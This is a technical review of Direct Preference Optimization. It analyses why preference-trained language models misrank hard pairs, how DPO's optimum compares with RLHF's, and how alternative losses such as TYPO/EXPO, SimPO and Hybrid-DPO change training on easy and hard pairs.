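DPO has no such target on a pair with a single label, so its loss always favours a larger relative margin. However, DPO weights each pair by σ(−beta × relative margin), which falls as the policy improves on the reference model, whichever response the policy ranks higher. Yuan and colleagues give an example with a beta of 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The relative margin is 2, so the weight has fallen from 0.5 to σ(−2), or 0.119, even though the policy still ranks the rejected response higher. They call this premature satisfaction. A loss without the reference margin would give the same pair a weight of σ(1), or 0.731.

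In the example, the implicit reward is already higher for the chosen response, but the policy still gives the rejected one a higher probability. The weight is usually described as higher when the reward estimate is wrong, which hides this problem. Papers such as *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) still describe it that way.

The effect is usually smaller than it is with a beta of 1. With a beta of 0.1, the same pair has a weight of 0.450, barely below its starting value. The weight falls to 0.119 only once the relative margin reaches 20, so at this setting premature satisfaction matters mainly for pairs with a large c.

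A simple calculation shows how much it matters for those pairs. Suppose each training step moves a pair's relative margin by an amount proportional to its weight, and nothing else affects the pair. The number of steps needed to change the order is then proportional to c + (exp(beta × c) − 1) / beta. At a beta of 0.1:

| c | Weight when the order changes | Steps needed, relative to c = 10 | Steps if the weight stayed constant |
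|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.047 | 8 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 56 | 5 |

A pair with a c of 50 has five times as far to go as one with a c of 10, but takes 56 times as many steps to correct. At a beta of 0.01, it takes only 5.6 times as many steps, because the weight hardly changes over these distances.

Yuan and colleagues used a beta of 0.01 in the DPO run that ended at 55.9% ranking accuracy. At that setting, a pair with a c of 100 still has a weight of 0.269 when its order changes, more than half the starting value. Premature satisfaction was therefore only part of the reason that the policy still misranked 44% of pairs, unless most of the wrongly ranked pairs had a c in the hundreds.

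### Are gradients small for hard pairs?

At the start of training, every pair has a gradient weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also states. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that the gradient is small whenever the reference margin is sufficiently negative, which is false at that stage.

The claim is true of pairs with the same policy margin. If two pairs both have a policy margin of −1 at a beta of 0.1, but one started at −3 and the other at −50, their weights are 0.450 and 0.007. But the second pair's weight is so small because training has already raised its margin by 49.

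Yang and colleagues also define an "undesirable solution space", the set of policies that improve on the reference model's margin for a pair but still prefer the rejected response. The policy margin then lies between the reference margin and zero. Every hard pair has such an interval, and training has to raise the policy margin through it to correct the pair.

They argue that policies can become trapped near the boundary because the weight approaches zero there. In fact, the weight approaches σ(−beta × c) as the policy margin approaches zero. With a beta of 0.1, that limit is 0.269 for a c of 10, which is too large to trap the policy. For a c of 50 it is 0.007, and the pair may well not cross the boundary before training ends. Even then the weight stays above zero, so the pair is moving slowly and is not stuck at a false optimum.

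To watch this happen, Yang and colleagues made Llama 3 8B Instruct a worse reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of a dataset. They then trained it with DPO on the rest of the data and plotted the share of training pairs in the interval. The share began at zero, rose as the policy improved on the reference model, and fell as some pairs moved into the right order, though many never did. This supports their account of the path that hard pairs take, but it is weaker evidence for their explanation, because the share would also stay high if training ended before the pairs had moved far enough.

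### Where a perfectly trained policy would stop

So far each pair has had one label, and the DPO loss has had no lowest point. If many raters judge the same pair, the loss does have one. Suppose a share α of them prefers the chosen response. A fraction α of the labels pushes the relative margin up and the rest push it down. The average loss is lowest when the probability inside the loss, σ(beta × relative margin), equals α. Solving for the policy margin gives

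**policy margin = reference margin + (1 / beta) × log(α / (1 − α))**

or, in terms of odds,

**policy odds = reference odds × (rater odds)^(1 / beta)**

Here the policy odds are the probability of the chosen response divided by the probability of the rejected one, and the rater odds are α / (1 − α). Chen and colleagues prove that RLHF has the same optimum as DPO if human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy is flexible enough to reach that optimum. For RLHF, the proof starts from the exact solution of the penalised objective, in which the log-odds shift by the reward difference divided by beta. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward difference is the log of the rater odds, which gives the same formula.

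If a pair has a c of 10, beta is 0.1, and 75% of raters prefer the chosen response, the rater odds are 3 and their logarithm is 1.10. Dividing by beta gives a shift of 11.0, so the policy margin ends at about +1.0 and the policy ranks the pair correctly. If only 60% prefer the chosen response, the shift is 4.1 and the policy margin ends at −5.9. The policy then ranks the pair incorrectly even at the optimum, although most raters prefer the chosen response.

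Correcting a pair requires agreement above σ(beta × c), which is 73% for this pair. At the same beta, the threshold is 52.5% for a pair with a c of 1, 95% for a c of 30, and 99.3% for a c of 50. Lowering beta to 0.01 reduces the threshold for a c of 50 to 62%.

Most datasets hold only one label per pair, which has the same effect on the loss as unanimous agreement, though Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two. One vote is a very poor estimate of α, but if training uses it as α, the optimal relative margin is infinite and every hard pair eventually ends up in the right order. The formula therefore describes DPO's optimum for representative votes. With single labels, the result depends largely on when training stops.

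### How far released models fall short

The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the optimum would rank correctly. To calculate it, Chen and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, which has votes from four raters on each pair. They didn't know which beta each developer had used, so they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum. The table compares the median with the accuracy they observed, leaving out ties.

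| Model | Observed, averaged log-probability | Median ideal | Observed, summed log-probability | Median ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gap runs from 19 points for Gemma on averaged log-probabilities to 59 points for Llama 2 on summed ones. On these figures, the objective's optimum explains only a small part of the errors, and most of them arise because the models are far from that optimum.

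The exact size of the gap is doubtful, though, because the ideal assumes perfect training on the same pairs used in the test. Zephyr's developers, for example, trained it on UltraFeedback, so its gap on AlpacaFarm combines a failure to fit preferences with a failure to generalize to new pairs.

Four votes per pair are also too few to estimate the rater odds precisely. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the minority share to 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero, which treats the odds as about 1,000 to 1. But if the true majority share were 84%, four raters would still all agree about half the time. At a beta of 0.1, odds of 1,000 to 1 shift the margin by 69, compared with about 17 for an 84% share.

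The lowest ideal accuracies are hard to reconcile with the formula. At a beta of 10, even odds of 1,000 to 1 shift the margin by only 0.69. Zephyr's starting model ranked about 42% of the pairs correctly on summed log-probabilities, yet its lowest ideal accuracy is 90%. To reach 90%, about five-sixths of the hard pairs would need a reference margin between −0.69 and 0, which is implausible for sums over whole responses. At a beta of 0.1, a three-to-one vote shifts the margin by 11 and a unanimous one by 69, so an ideal far above 42% is believable. The gap is probably large, but the 59-point figure needs recalculating before anyone relies on it.

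### When DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent

The original case for DPO was that it pursues the same objective as RLHF. Yang and colleagues argue that this is true only if the reference margin of every pair satisfies

**reference margin > −(reward difference) / beta**

Since the reward difference is the logarithm of the rater odds, this condition is equivalent to the dividing line in the previous formula. At a beta of 0.1, a pair with a c of 10 meets the condition with 75% agreement but not with 60%. When a pair doesn't meet it, they say, RLHF settles on a policy that prefers the rejected response. DPO instead increases the relative margin without limit, so the two methods have different goals.

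The condition correctly identifies the pairs that the RLHF optimum ranks wrongly. It does not identify the pairs on which DPO and RLHF differ, because the argument for it assumes representative preferences for RLHF but one-way labels for DPO. With representative labels on the 60% pair, both methods end at a policy margin of −5.9, as the proof by Chen and colleagues implies, even though the pair fails the condition.

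When each pair has a single label, RLHF and DPO differ even on pairs that meet the condition. For the 75% pair, RLHF with the true reward stops at about +1.0, while the DPO loss keeps falling beyond that point. In their proof, Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, slightly raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and show that the DPO loss falls. That step works for any pair with a one-way label, whatever its reference margin, so the difference comes from the labels and how each method handles them. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues do acknowledge that the substitution used to derive the DPO loss is valid whichever response the optimal policy prefers.

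Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs fail the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at a beta of 0.1. This figure is less informative than it seems, most likely because the reward scores were not on the Bradley–Terry scale. The average reward difference divided by beta was only 0.20, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.7. The average reward difference was therefore 0.02, which on the Bradley–Terry scale would mean that only 50.5% of raters prefer the chosen response.

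With a correction that small, failing the condition is practically the same as being a hard pair. In the three deliberately worsened reference models, for instance, 53.2%, 56.9% and 60.1% of pairs were hard, and 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0% failed the condition. If raters agreed 75% of the time on every pair and the reference margins followed a bell curve, a little over a third of pairs would fail in the original model.

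DPO can also be viewed as a ranking loss whose target is the reference margin. As beta grows very large, the loss divided by beta approaches zero for any pair whose policy margin exceeds its reference margin, and otherwise approaches the shortfall. The target is negative on a hard pair, which Yang and colleagues use to explain how a policy can reach a low loss while preferring rejected responses. This account is only approximate at finite beta. At a beta of 0.1, a pair that has just matched its reference margin still has a loss of 0.693, or 6.9 after division by beta, so DPO keeps raising the policy margin well past the target.

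### The case for leaving some pairs wrong

A model can also rank a pair wrongly because the objective its developers chose favors that result. Yang and colleagues accept this for RLHF, whose optimum balances reward against distance from the reference model. A developer who finds too many pairs ranked wrongly can lower beta or improve the reward model. Yang and colleagues object to DPO because developers can't detect the problem from its loss curve.

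There are good reasons for the compromise. In the pair with a c of 10, the reference model makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. If raters prefer the chosen response by only 60 to 40, that is weak evidence for reversing such large odds. A fading weight can also help when the label is wrong and the reference model is right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their loss, which keeps the push strong on hard pairs, may amplify errors in such cases.

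A model that ranks a pair wrongly can also still give good answers. In the autumn leaves example, the rejected response was "Because they get cold" and the reference margin was −78. Any particular 150-token explanation has a tiny probability, because there are so many other ways to word it. A model could give a good explanation nearly every time and still assign the exact text of the preferred one a lower probability than the four-word reply. Chen and colleagues say they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

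This defence is strong for pairs on which raters are divided, but much weaker where nearly all of them agree and c is modest. It also assumes that the policy has reached the compromise between reward and distance. If the idealised accuracies are roughly right, a policy that optimised the objective would correct far more pairs than released models do, and staying close to the reference model can't justify the difference. A DPO run on single labels has no fixed compromise to reach, so which pairs stay wrong depends partly on when the developer stops training.

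### Pairs that share parameters

All these results, and the table of training steps above, assume that nothing else in training affects the pair being corrected. The loss threshold shows how far a pair's loss must fall before the model ranks it correctly, but doesn't predict whether a training run will lower it that far. Chen and colleagues describe their analysis as independent of the optimiser and limited to the training data.

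In a real network, the same parameters determine the probabilities of every response. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* analyzes a simplified model of this, in which each response has a list of numerical features. Each pair has a feature difference, which is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along that difference, which also changes the margin of every other pair whose feature difference is not at right angles to the first. The other pair's margin rises if the two differences point in similar directions and falls if they point in opposing ones.

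A hard pair can therefore move into the right order with almost no weight of its own, because updates on similar pairs also change it. It can also stay wrong with a weight near one half, because updates on other pairs cancel its own. Telling these cases apart requires the gradient of each pair, which researchers do not always save. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), for example, derives a link between the properties of pairs and the first DPO update, but the per-pair gradients needed to test it were not saved.

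## Why keeping easy pairs can conflict with correcting hard ones

The model uses the same parameters for every pair, so an update that helps with a hard pair can do harm elsewhere. Suppose three in four raters prefer the chosen response in an easy pair, and the reference model gives that response three times the probability of the rejected one. Training might make the chosen response less likely than the rejected one, reversing the correct ranking. It might instead raise the odds from 3 to 1 to a million to 1, which keeps the ranking but no longer reflects how divided the raters are. Or it might leave this pair's probabilities unchanged but make the answers the model generates worse.

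Ranking accuracy can show only that a model no longer ranks some pairs correctly, while win rate, which compares generated answers, can show that its writing has become worse. Neither measures whether the model's probabilities match the raters' views.

The formula for DPO's optimum helps distinguish these losses. When the votes are representative, the optimum shifts every pair towards the response that most raters prefer, so an easy pair keeps its ranking as long as the majority prefers the chosen response. The optimum can still make an accurate probability less accurate. An easy pair can lose its correct ranking when the model cannot reach the optimum, or when training stops before it does.

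### One penalty for good and bad prompts

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) divides prompts into good ones, where the reference model already matches the raters, and bad ones, where it is far off. If 75% of raters prefer response A to response B, for example, a model that matches them gives A three times the probability of B. Ideally, training would leave the policy alone on good prompts and move it towards the raters on bad ones. The paper proves that, for a broad family of losses, any setting that improves the policy on bad prompts makes it worse on good ones.

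Every loss in the family starts from the ratio of policy probability to reference probability for each response. It applies an increasing function to both ratios, subtracts one result from the other, and feeds the difference into a second function that never falls again once it starts to rise. DPO and IPO belong to the family because they use the logarithm as the increasing function, which makes the difference the relative margin. f-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance, also belongs. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem and places SimPO and KTO outside the family.

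The proof assumes that each prompt has a single pair of responses, that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model and are never unanimous, and that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. Under these assumptions, the loss splits into a separate term for each prompt. Improving on a bad prompt requires the policy to differ from the reference model, so the relative margin at the minimum must be nonzero, whereas preserving a good prompt requires it to be exactly zero. The claimed contradiction depends on both prompts having the same minimiser.

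That last step does not always hold, because the minimiser depends on the votes. For DPO, the formula for the optimum gives a shift of zero when raters split evenly between two responses. If the reference model gives those responses equal probability, they stay equally likely however much DPO changes other prompts. The theorem therefore needs an exception for ties. Otherwise, the conclusion holds for DPO and IPO, since any majority produces a shift. The step needs a separate argument for the rest of the family.

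The 2025 paper gives a simpler explanation. For almost any set of votes, moving the relative margin away from its starting value of zero can lower the DPO and IPO losses, even if the reference model already matches the raters.

### The same beta on an easy pair and a hard pair

Take two pairs on which 75% of raters prefer the chosen response. The hard pair has a reference margin of −20. The easy pair has reference odds of 3 to 1, a margin of +1.1, which already matches the raters. At DPO's optimum both margins move by log 3 divided by beta:

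| Beta | Shift in both pairs | Hard pair's final margin | Easy pair's final margin | Easy pair's final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −18.9 | +2.2 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | −9.0 | +12.1 | 177,147 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 22.0 | +2.0 | +23.1 | About 10 billion to 1 |

Correcting the hard pair takes a log-odds shift of more than 20, so beta must be below about 0.055. At that setting, the easy pair also shifts by 20, which keeps its ranking but raises its odds from 3 to 1 to about 1.5 billion to 1.

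Changing to IPO doesn't help. With the same votes, IPO's optimum shifts each pair by 1/(4τ), which is half of IPO's target. A shift of 20 requires a τ below 0.0125, and the easy pair again moves as far as the hard one.

Whether this counts as damage depends on what the developer wants. RLHF was designed to raise reward, not to reproduce the spread of opinion among raters. If a quarter of raters pick a wrong answer to a factual question, a developer would not want the model to give that answer a quarter of the time. But on matters of taste, such as whether advice should be blunt or gentle, it is a loss if the model almost never writes what a quarter of people prefer. In 2025, Hu and colleagues acknowledged that how much it matters to recover the raters' proportions may depend on the application.

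Both papers test preservation on a toy problem with two prompts and three possible responses to each. On the good prompt, the raters' preferences and the reference model both correspond to probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. As beta fell, DPO, IPO and f-DPO moved further from these values. According to the formula for the optimum, DPO would end at about 78%, 20% and 2% even at a beta of 1. Here too, training distorts the probabilities but keeps the responses in the right order.

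The bad prompt in the same test shows a different weakness. The raters' preferences correspond to probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% for the three responses, while the reference model gives 60%, 20% and 20%. Raters are evenly split between the first and third responses, so DPO's optimum keeps the reference model's 3 to 1 odds between them for any value of beta. A tie between raters therefore preserves the reference model's odds whether those odds are good or bad.

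### Losses that leave a matched pair alone

The alternative loss that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2024, called TYPO, separates learning from the raters and staying near the reference model:

**loss = −log σ(policy margin) + λ × KL(reference from policy)**

The first part of the loss is the DPO loss with a beta of 1 and no reference margin. Averaged over representative votes, it is lowest when the policy's odds equal the raters' odds. The second part is lowest when the policy equals the reference model. Developers estimate it from responses sampled from the reference model, which need no labels. λ sets the balance between the two parts. On a good prompt, both parts have the same minimum, so the policy stays where it is for any λ. The minima differ on a bad prompt, and the policy settles between them.

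If only two responses were possible and each prompt counted equally in both parts, the chosen response would end with a probability of

(rater share + λ × reference probability) / (1 + λ)

For the easy pair, this is 75% at every λ. For the hard pair, the reference probability is almost zero, so the result is 75% divided by (1 + λ), and the policy ranks the pair correctly at any λ below 0.5. A single setting of λ can therefore correct the hard pair while keeping the easy pair correct, which DPO could not do.

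The guarantee depends on representative votes, but most datasets have only one label per pair. If a flexible model fits the single label on the easy pair as if it were a unanimous vote, the same formula at a λ of 0.05 gives the chosen response a probability of 98.8%, or odds of 83 to 1. This is a far smaller change than DPO makes, but it still doesn't preserve the original preference. A real model might do better by learning from the mixed labels on similar pairs.

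In 2025, Hu and colleagues kept this loss under the name EXPO and added a second version. The second version pulls the chosen response's share of the pair's combined probability towards a weighted average of the reference model's value and the raters'. With a weight of 0.2 on the reference model, the hard pair's target is 60% and the easy pair's stays at 75%.

Their tests on real data measured the model's writing. On AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Llama 3 8B had a win rate of 14.64% when trained with the second version and 14.62% with DPO. Adjusted for length, the rates were 20.32% and 16.71%. On HH-RLHF, they generated 25 answers to each test prompt, and the EXPO models' answers were somewhat more varied. The share of distinct word pairs, for instance, was 0.33 to 0.35, against 0.29 for DPO. A policy that keeps moderate odds should produce more varied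 answers, but an average over all prompts can't show whether the gain came from preserving good odds.

### When one model cannot fit every comparison

The toy problem gives each prompt its own parameters, so training on one prompt can't affect the other. In real training, the architecture, weight decay or early stopping always restricts the policies a model can reach. In 2024, Hu and colleagues added the same weight penalty to DPO and to RLHF with the true reward. The two methods reached the same policy without the penalty, but their policies moved apart as the penalty grew.

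They explain this with a simple case in which two responses start out equally likely and beta is 1. RLHF then minimises the KL divergence of the policy from the ideal policy, while DPO minimises the KL divergence of the ideal policy from the policy. Both divergences are zero at the ideal policy, but if the model can't reach it, they generally have different minima.

DPO estimates a reward function, but it can return only reward functions implied by a reachable policy. If the true reward function is not among them, DPO is misspecified. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO picks the reachable reward function whose predicted votes are closest to the real ones, measured by a KL divergence that weights each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. If the true reward function is reachable, DPO finds it regardless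 of the weights. If not, the result depends on which comparisons are frequent, even with unlimited and perfectly representative votes.

Their example has one prompt, three responses and one adjustable parameter, θ. The responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of raters prefer B to A, 73% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The policy's probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. In the reference model, θ is zero, so all three responses are equally likely.

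A positive θ ranks the responses A, C, B, and a negative θ ranks them B, C, A. The true order, B, A, C, is out of reach. Gopalan and colleagues show that when comparisons of A with C greatly outnumber the rest, DPO raises θ to fit them, which also puts A above B. Solving their equation for several mixes of data shows how sharply the result depends on the counts:

| A–C comparisons for every one A–B and one B–C comparison | Beta × θ at DPO's optimum | Policy's order |
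|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.43 | B, C, A |
| 3.65 | 0 | All equal |
| 10 | +0.40 | A, C, B |
| No other comparisons | +1.00 | A, C, B |

Above a ratio of about 3.65, the policy prefers A to B although 73% of raters prefer B. The average reward of its answers also drops. At a beta of 10, with A–C comparisons dominating completely, it falls from 2.00 before training to 1.97 after DPO.

No pair in this example is easy or hard, because the reference model ranks all three responses equally. If its θ were −0.1 instead, it would rank them B, C, A, making the pairs B–A and B–C easy and A–C hard. Correcting the hard pair requires a positive θ, but every positive θ reverses both easy pairs. No loss function can avoid this, because no policy in the family ranks all three pairs correctly. RLHF with the true reward would lower θ further, keeping the two easy pairs correct and leaving the hard one wrong. That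 is the better outcome here, because the model then gives its best answer, B, more often.

This example shows that correcting one ranking can make another wrong, but not how often that happens in language models. Gopalan and colleagues base their analysis on an approximation that is accurate when beta is large, while DPO runs on language models often use a beta of 0.1 or less. A model with billions of parameters also has far more freedom than one with a single parameter θ. The runs by Chen and colleagues corrected many more training pairs when training continued past the point of overfitting, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the main reason those pairs were wrong earlier. Early stopping is a more plausible explanation.

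The effect of the counts may carry over better to real datasets, which rarely repeat the same pair but can contain thousands of similar ones. If most comparisons favor one feature, such as added detail, an update that fits them could lower the margins of the few pairs in which the better response is brief. The proof suggests that this can happen but does not measure the size of the effect.

### Training on a second objective

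Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured how training on new pairs affects the way a model of current size handles old ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two objectives in sequence, for one epoch each. They did this on four datasets, using both orders of the objectives on each. They updated only LoRA adapters, small added matrices that hold about 1% of the model's parameters. DPO's beta was 0.3, and every run used the same random seed.

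The datasets differ in how their two objectives relate. HH-RLHF has separate helpfulness and harmlessness sets with almost no prompts in common. The team built pairs for verbosity and for coherence from HelpSteer2, which rates each response on several qualities. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, so the signal is strong. UltraFeedback's two objectives, instruction following and honesty, mostly reward the same responses.

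The next table shows results for the first objective on held-out pairs. In both columns, the reward margin is beta times the relative margin, measured from the original model. Accuracy is implicit-reward accuracy.

| Dataset | First objective → second | First objective's reward margin, before → after second stage | First objective's accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless → helpful | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
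| HH-RLHF | Helpful → harmless | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless → helpful | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful → harmless | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions → honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
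| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

The largest loss was on HH-RLHF, where harmlessness training removed 68.8% of the average helpfulness margin. This loss was small in absolute terms. The relative margin, obtained by dividing by beta, fell from about 2.4 to 0.8, so the model still favoured the helpful responses slightly more than it had before any training. On UltraFeedback, training on the second objective strengthened the first.

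On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin almost doubled during harmlessness training, while accuracy fell by about 10 points. The average rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others.

These figures are not retention rates, because implicit-reward accuracy does not show which pairs stayed in the right order. They are evidence of lost progress on a preference, but not of lost rankings or worse writing.

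Bhandari and colleagues also sorted each objective's test pairs into quarters by the policy margin after the first stage, calculated from log-probabilities averaged per token. The table shows the average change in that margin during the second stage. A minus sign means the margin fell, whereas the paper uses the opposite sign.

| First objective, with the second in brackets | Lowest-margin quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest-margin quarter | Pairs that gained |
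|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmless (helpful) | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF helpful (harmless) | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 | 39.3% |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity (coherence) | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer2 coherence (verbosity) | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 | 43.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmless (helpful) | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 | 71.8% |
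| PKU-SafeRLHF helpful (harmless) | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback instructions (honesty) | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 | 80.8% |
| UltraFeedback honesty (instructions) | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 | 78.3% |

Later training only sometimes hurts the pairs that a model ranks most confidently. The quarter of pairs with the highest margins loses the most in only two rows, HH-RLHF helpfulness and HelpSteer2 coherence, and gains the most in five others. On HH-RLHF harmlessness, the losses fall mainly on the two quarters with the lowest margins.

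The sorting itself may explain part of the pattern in the two losing cases. Some pairs reach the top quarter because the first stage happened to raise their margins unusually far, and further training of almost any kind would tend to undo that. The coherence row looks much like this, with small gains at the bottom and small losses at the top. The effect can't explain the five rows in which the top quarter gained most, since it tends to lower that quarter's margins.

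These quarters also differ from the division into easy and hard pairs. The sorting uses the policy margin after the first stage, not the reference margin, and a pair in the lowest quarter may still be in the right order.

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the two objectives conflict by comparing their gradients at five to eight points in each run. The average cosines ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, where −1 would mean direct opposition and 0 would mean the gradients are at right angles. The second stage also moved the adapters almost exactly at right angles to the first stage's direction. These results count against direct opposition as the cause of the losses. Bhandari and colleagues think gradual drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of the earlier data is more likely, and they call the evidence suggestive.

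Individual pairs can conflict even when the average cosine between gradients is near zero. The gradient for a whole objective sums the gradients of many pairs, and some can oppose the new objective while others support it. Consistent with this, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF gained margin during harmlessness training, and most of the others lost some. Gradients from small batches are also noisy, and noise pushes the measured cosine towards zero.

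The study tests how a later objective affects an earlier one, which differs from training on easy and hard pairs in one dataset. Its second stage included no pairs from the first objective, so no updates from those pairs could maintain their margins. In an ordinary DPO run, the easy pairs stay in the data and their own updates counteract drops in their margins, though some still end up in the wrong order.

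### More corrections and better answers

The remaining possibility is that training corrects hard pairs, keeps the easy ones, and still makes the model write worse. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a setting, γ, that scales the reference margin in the DPO loss:

**loss = −log σ( beta × (policy margin − γ × reference margin) )**

A γ of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a γ of 0 removes the reference margin. The setting also changes which pairs get the strongest push. At a beta of 0.1, two pairs with reference margins of −20 and +20 start with these weights:

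| γ | Hard pair (−20) | Easy pair (+20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Lowering γ below 1 therefore concentrates training on hard pairs, and raising it above 1 concentrates training on easy ones.

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with nine values of γ from 0 to 2, for five epochs each. They measured the ranking accuracy and win rate of the best model at each value, using GPT-4 to judge win rate on 500 responses to training prompts. They also tracked both measures through a single epoch of ordinary DPO. They then plotted the results against how far the model's weights had moved from their starting point.

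In both experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were still close to the reference model. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling when win rate began to drop, so a developer watching only that loss would have missed the change. With larger values of γ, which keep more of the reference model's influence, the two measures continued to move together.

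Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because γ changes both the balance between pairs and how far the weights move. The test is also small. It covers one model and one dataset, and with 500 responses, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. The curves also don't show how many hard pairs the model had corrected when its writing began to get worse.

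If a model can rank more pairs correctly while writing worse answers, one could argue that only win rate matters. People read what a chat model writes but never see the probability it assigns to someone else's text. Chen and colleagues make the related point that a model could reach high ranking accuracy by becoming a good classifier of preference pairs and still write badly. On this view, a hard pair that the model still ranks incorrectly is a problem only if correcting it would improve the model's answers.

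The argument is a sound reason not to score chat models by their correction rate, but a less convincing reason to ignore rankings altogether. Developers also have language models judge other models' answers and produce their own training signals, and Chen and colleagues warn that poor rankings in these uses can feed back into later training.

Win rate also rewards the loss of probability described earlier. Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A model that always gives A wins 56% of comparisons against one that gives A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, if ties count as half. The first model has the higher win rate even though it doesn't match the raters' proportions. The two models have equal ranking accuracy, and the second is better by the standard in the preservation proof.

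## Experiments that change the loss for easy or hard pairs

The γ experiment by Chen and colleagues scaled the reference margin by the same factor in every pair. Later methods vary the treatment from pair to pair. Some train harder on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly, while others give those pairs less weight. Papers for both approaches report higher scores than DPO on the same benchmarks.

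Most of those scores come from two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and reports both a raw and a length-controlled win rate. Arena-Hard similarly compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of an older GPT-4.

### Dropping the reference margin

SimPO drops the reference margin from every pair. Its loss is

**loss = −log σ( beta × average policy margin − target )**

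where the average policy margin is the chosen response's log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. The weight on a pair then depends only on how the policy itself ranks the two responses.

Hybrid-DPO, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2026, drops the reference margin only when it is negative:

**loss = −log σ( beta × (policy margin − max(0, reference margin)) )**

For an easy pair, this is the ordinary DPO loss. For a hard pair, the reference margin is set to zero, which prevents premature satisfaction, where DPO's training signal weakens too early. The table gives the weights at a beta of 0.1 for a hard pair with a reference margin of −20 and an easy pair with a reference margin of +20. The "no reference" column is a simplified SimPO, without length averaging or a target margin.

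| | Policy margin | DPO | No reference | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pair, start | −20 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Hard pair after a gain of 10 | −10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Hard pair after a gain of 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Easy pair, start | +20 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Easy pair after a loss of 10 | +10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The last row shows the benefit of the reference margin. When the model's margin on an easy pair starts to shrink, Hybrid-DPO counters the change as strongly as DPO does, while a loss without a reference margin has little effect until the model is close to reversing the pair's order. In principle, Hybrid-DPO should therefore keep more easy pairs in the correct order than a reference-free loss.

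SimPO's target makes it favor hard pairs less than the simplified column suggests. Take two pairs with average policy margins of −0.1 and +0.1 per token, and a beta of 2, one of the two values Yuan and colleagues tried for SimPO. Without a target, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. With a target of 1, they are 0.77 and 0.69, so the two pairs count almost equally. This is why *FocalPO* lists SimPO among the methods that reduce the emphasis on wrongly ranked pairs, although Yuan and colleagues cite it as a method that keeps the weights of these pairs high.

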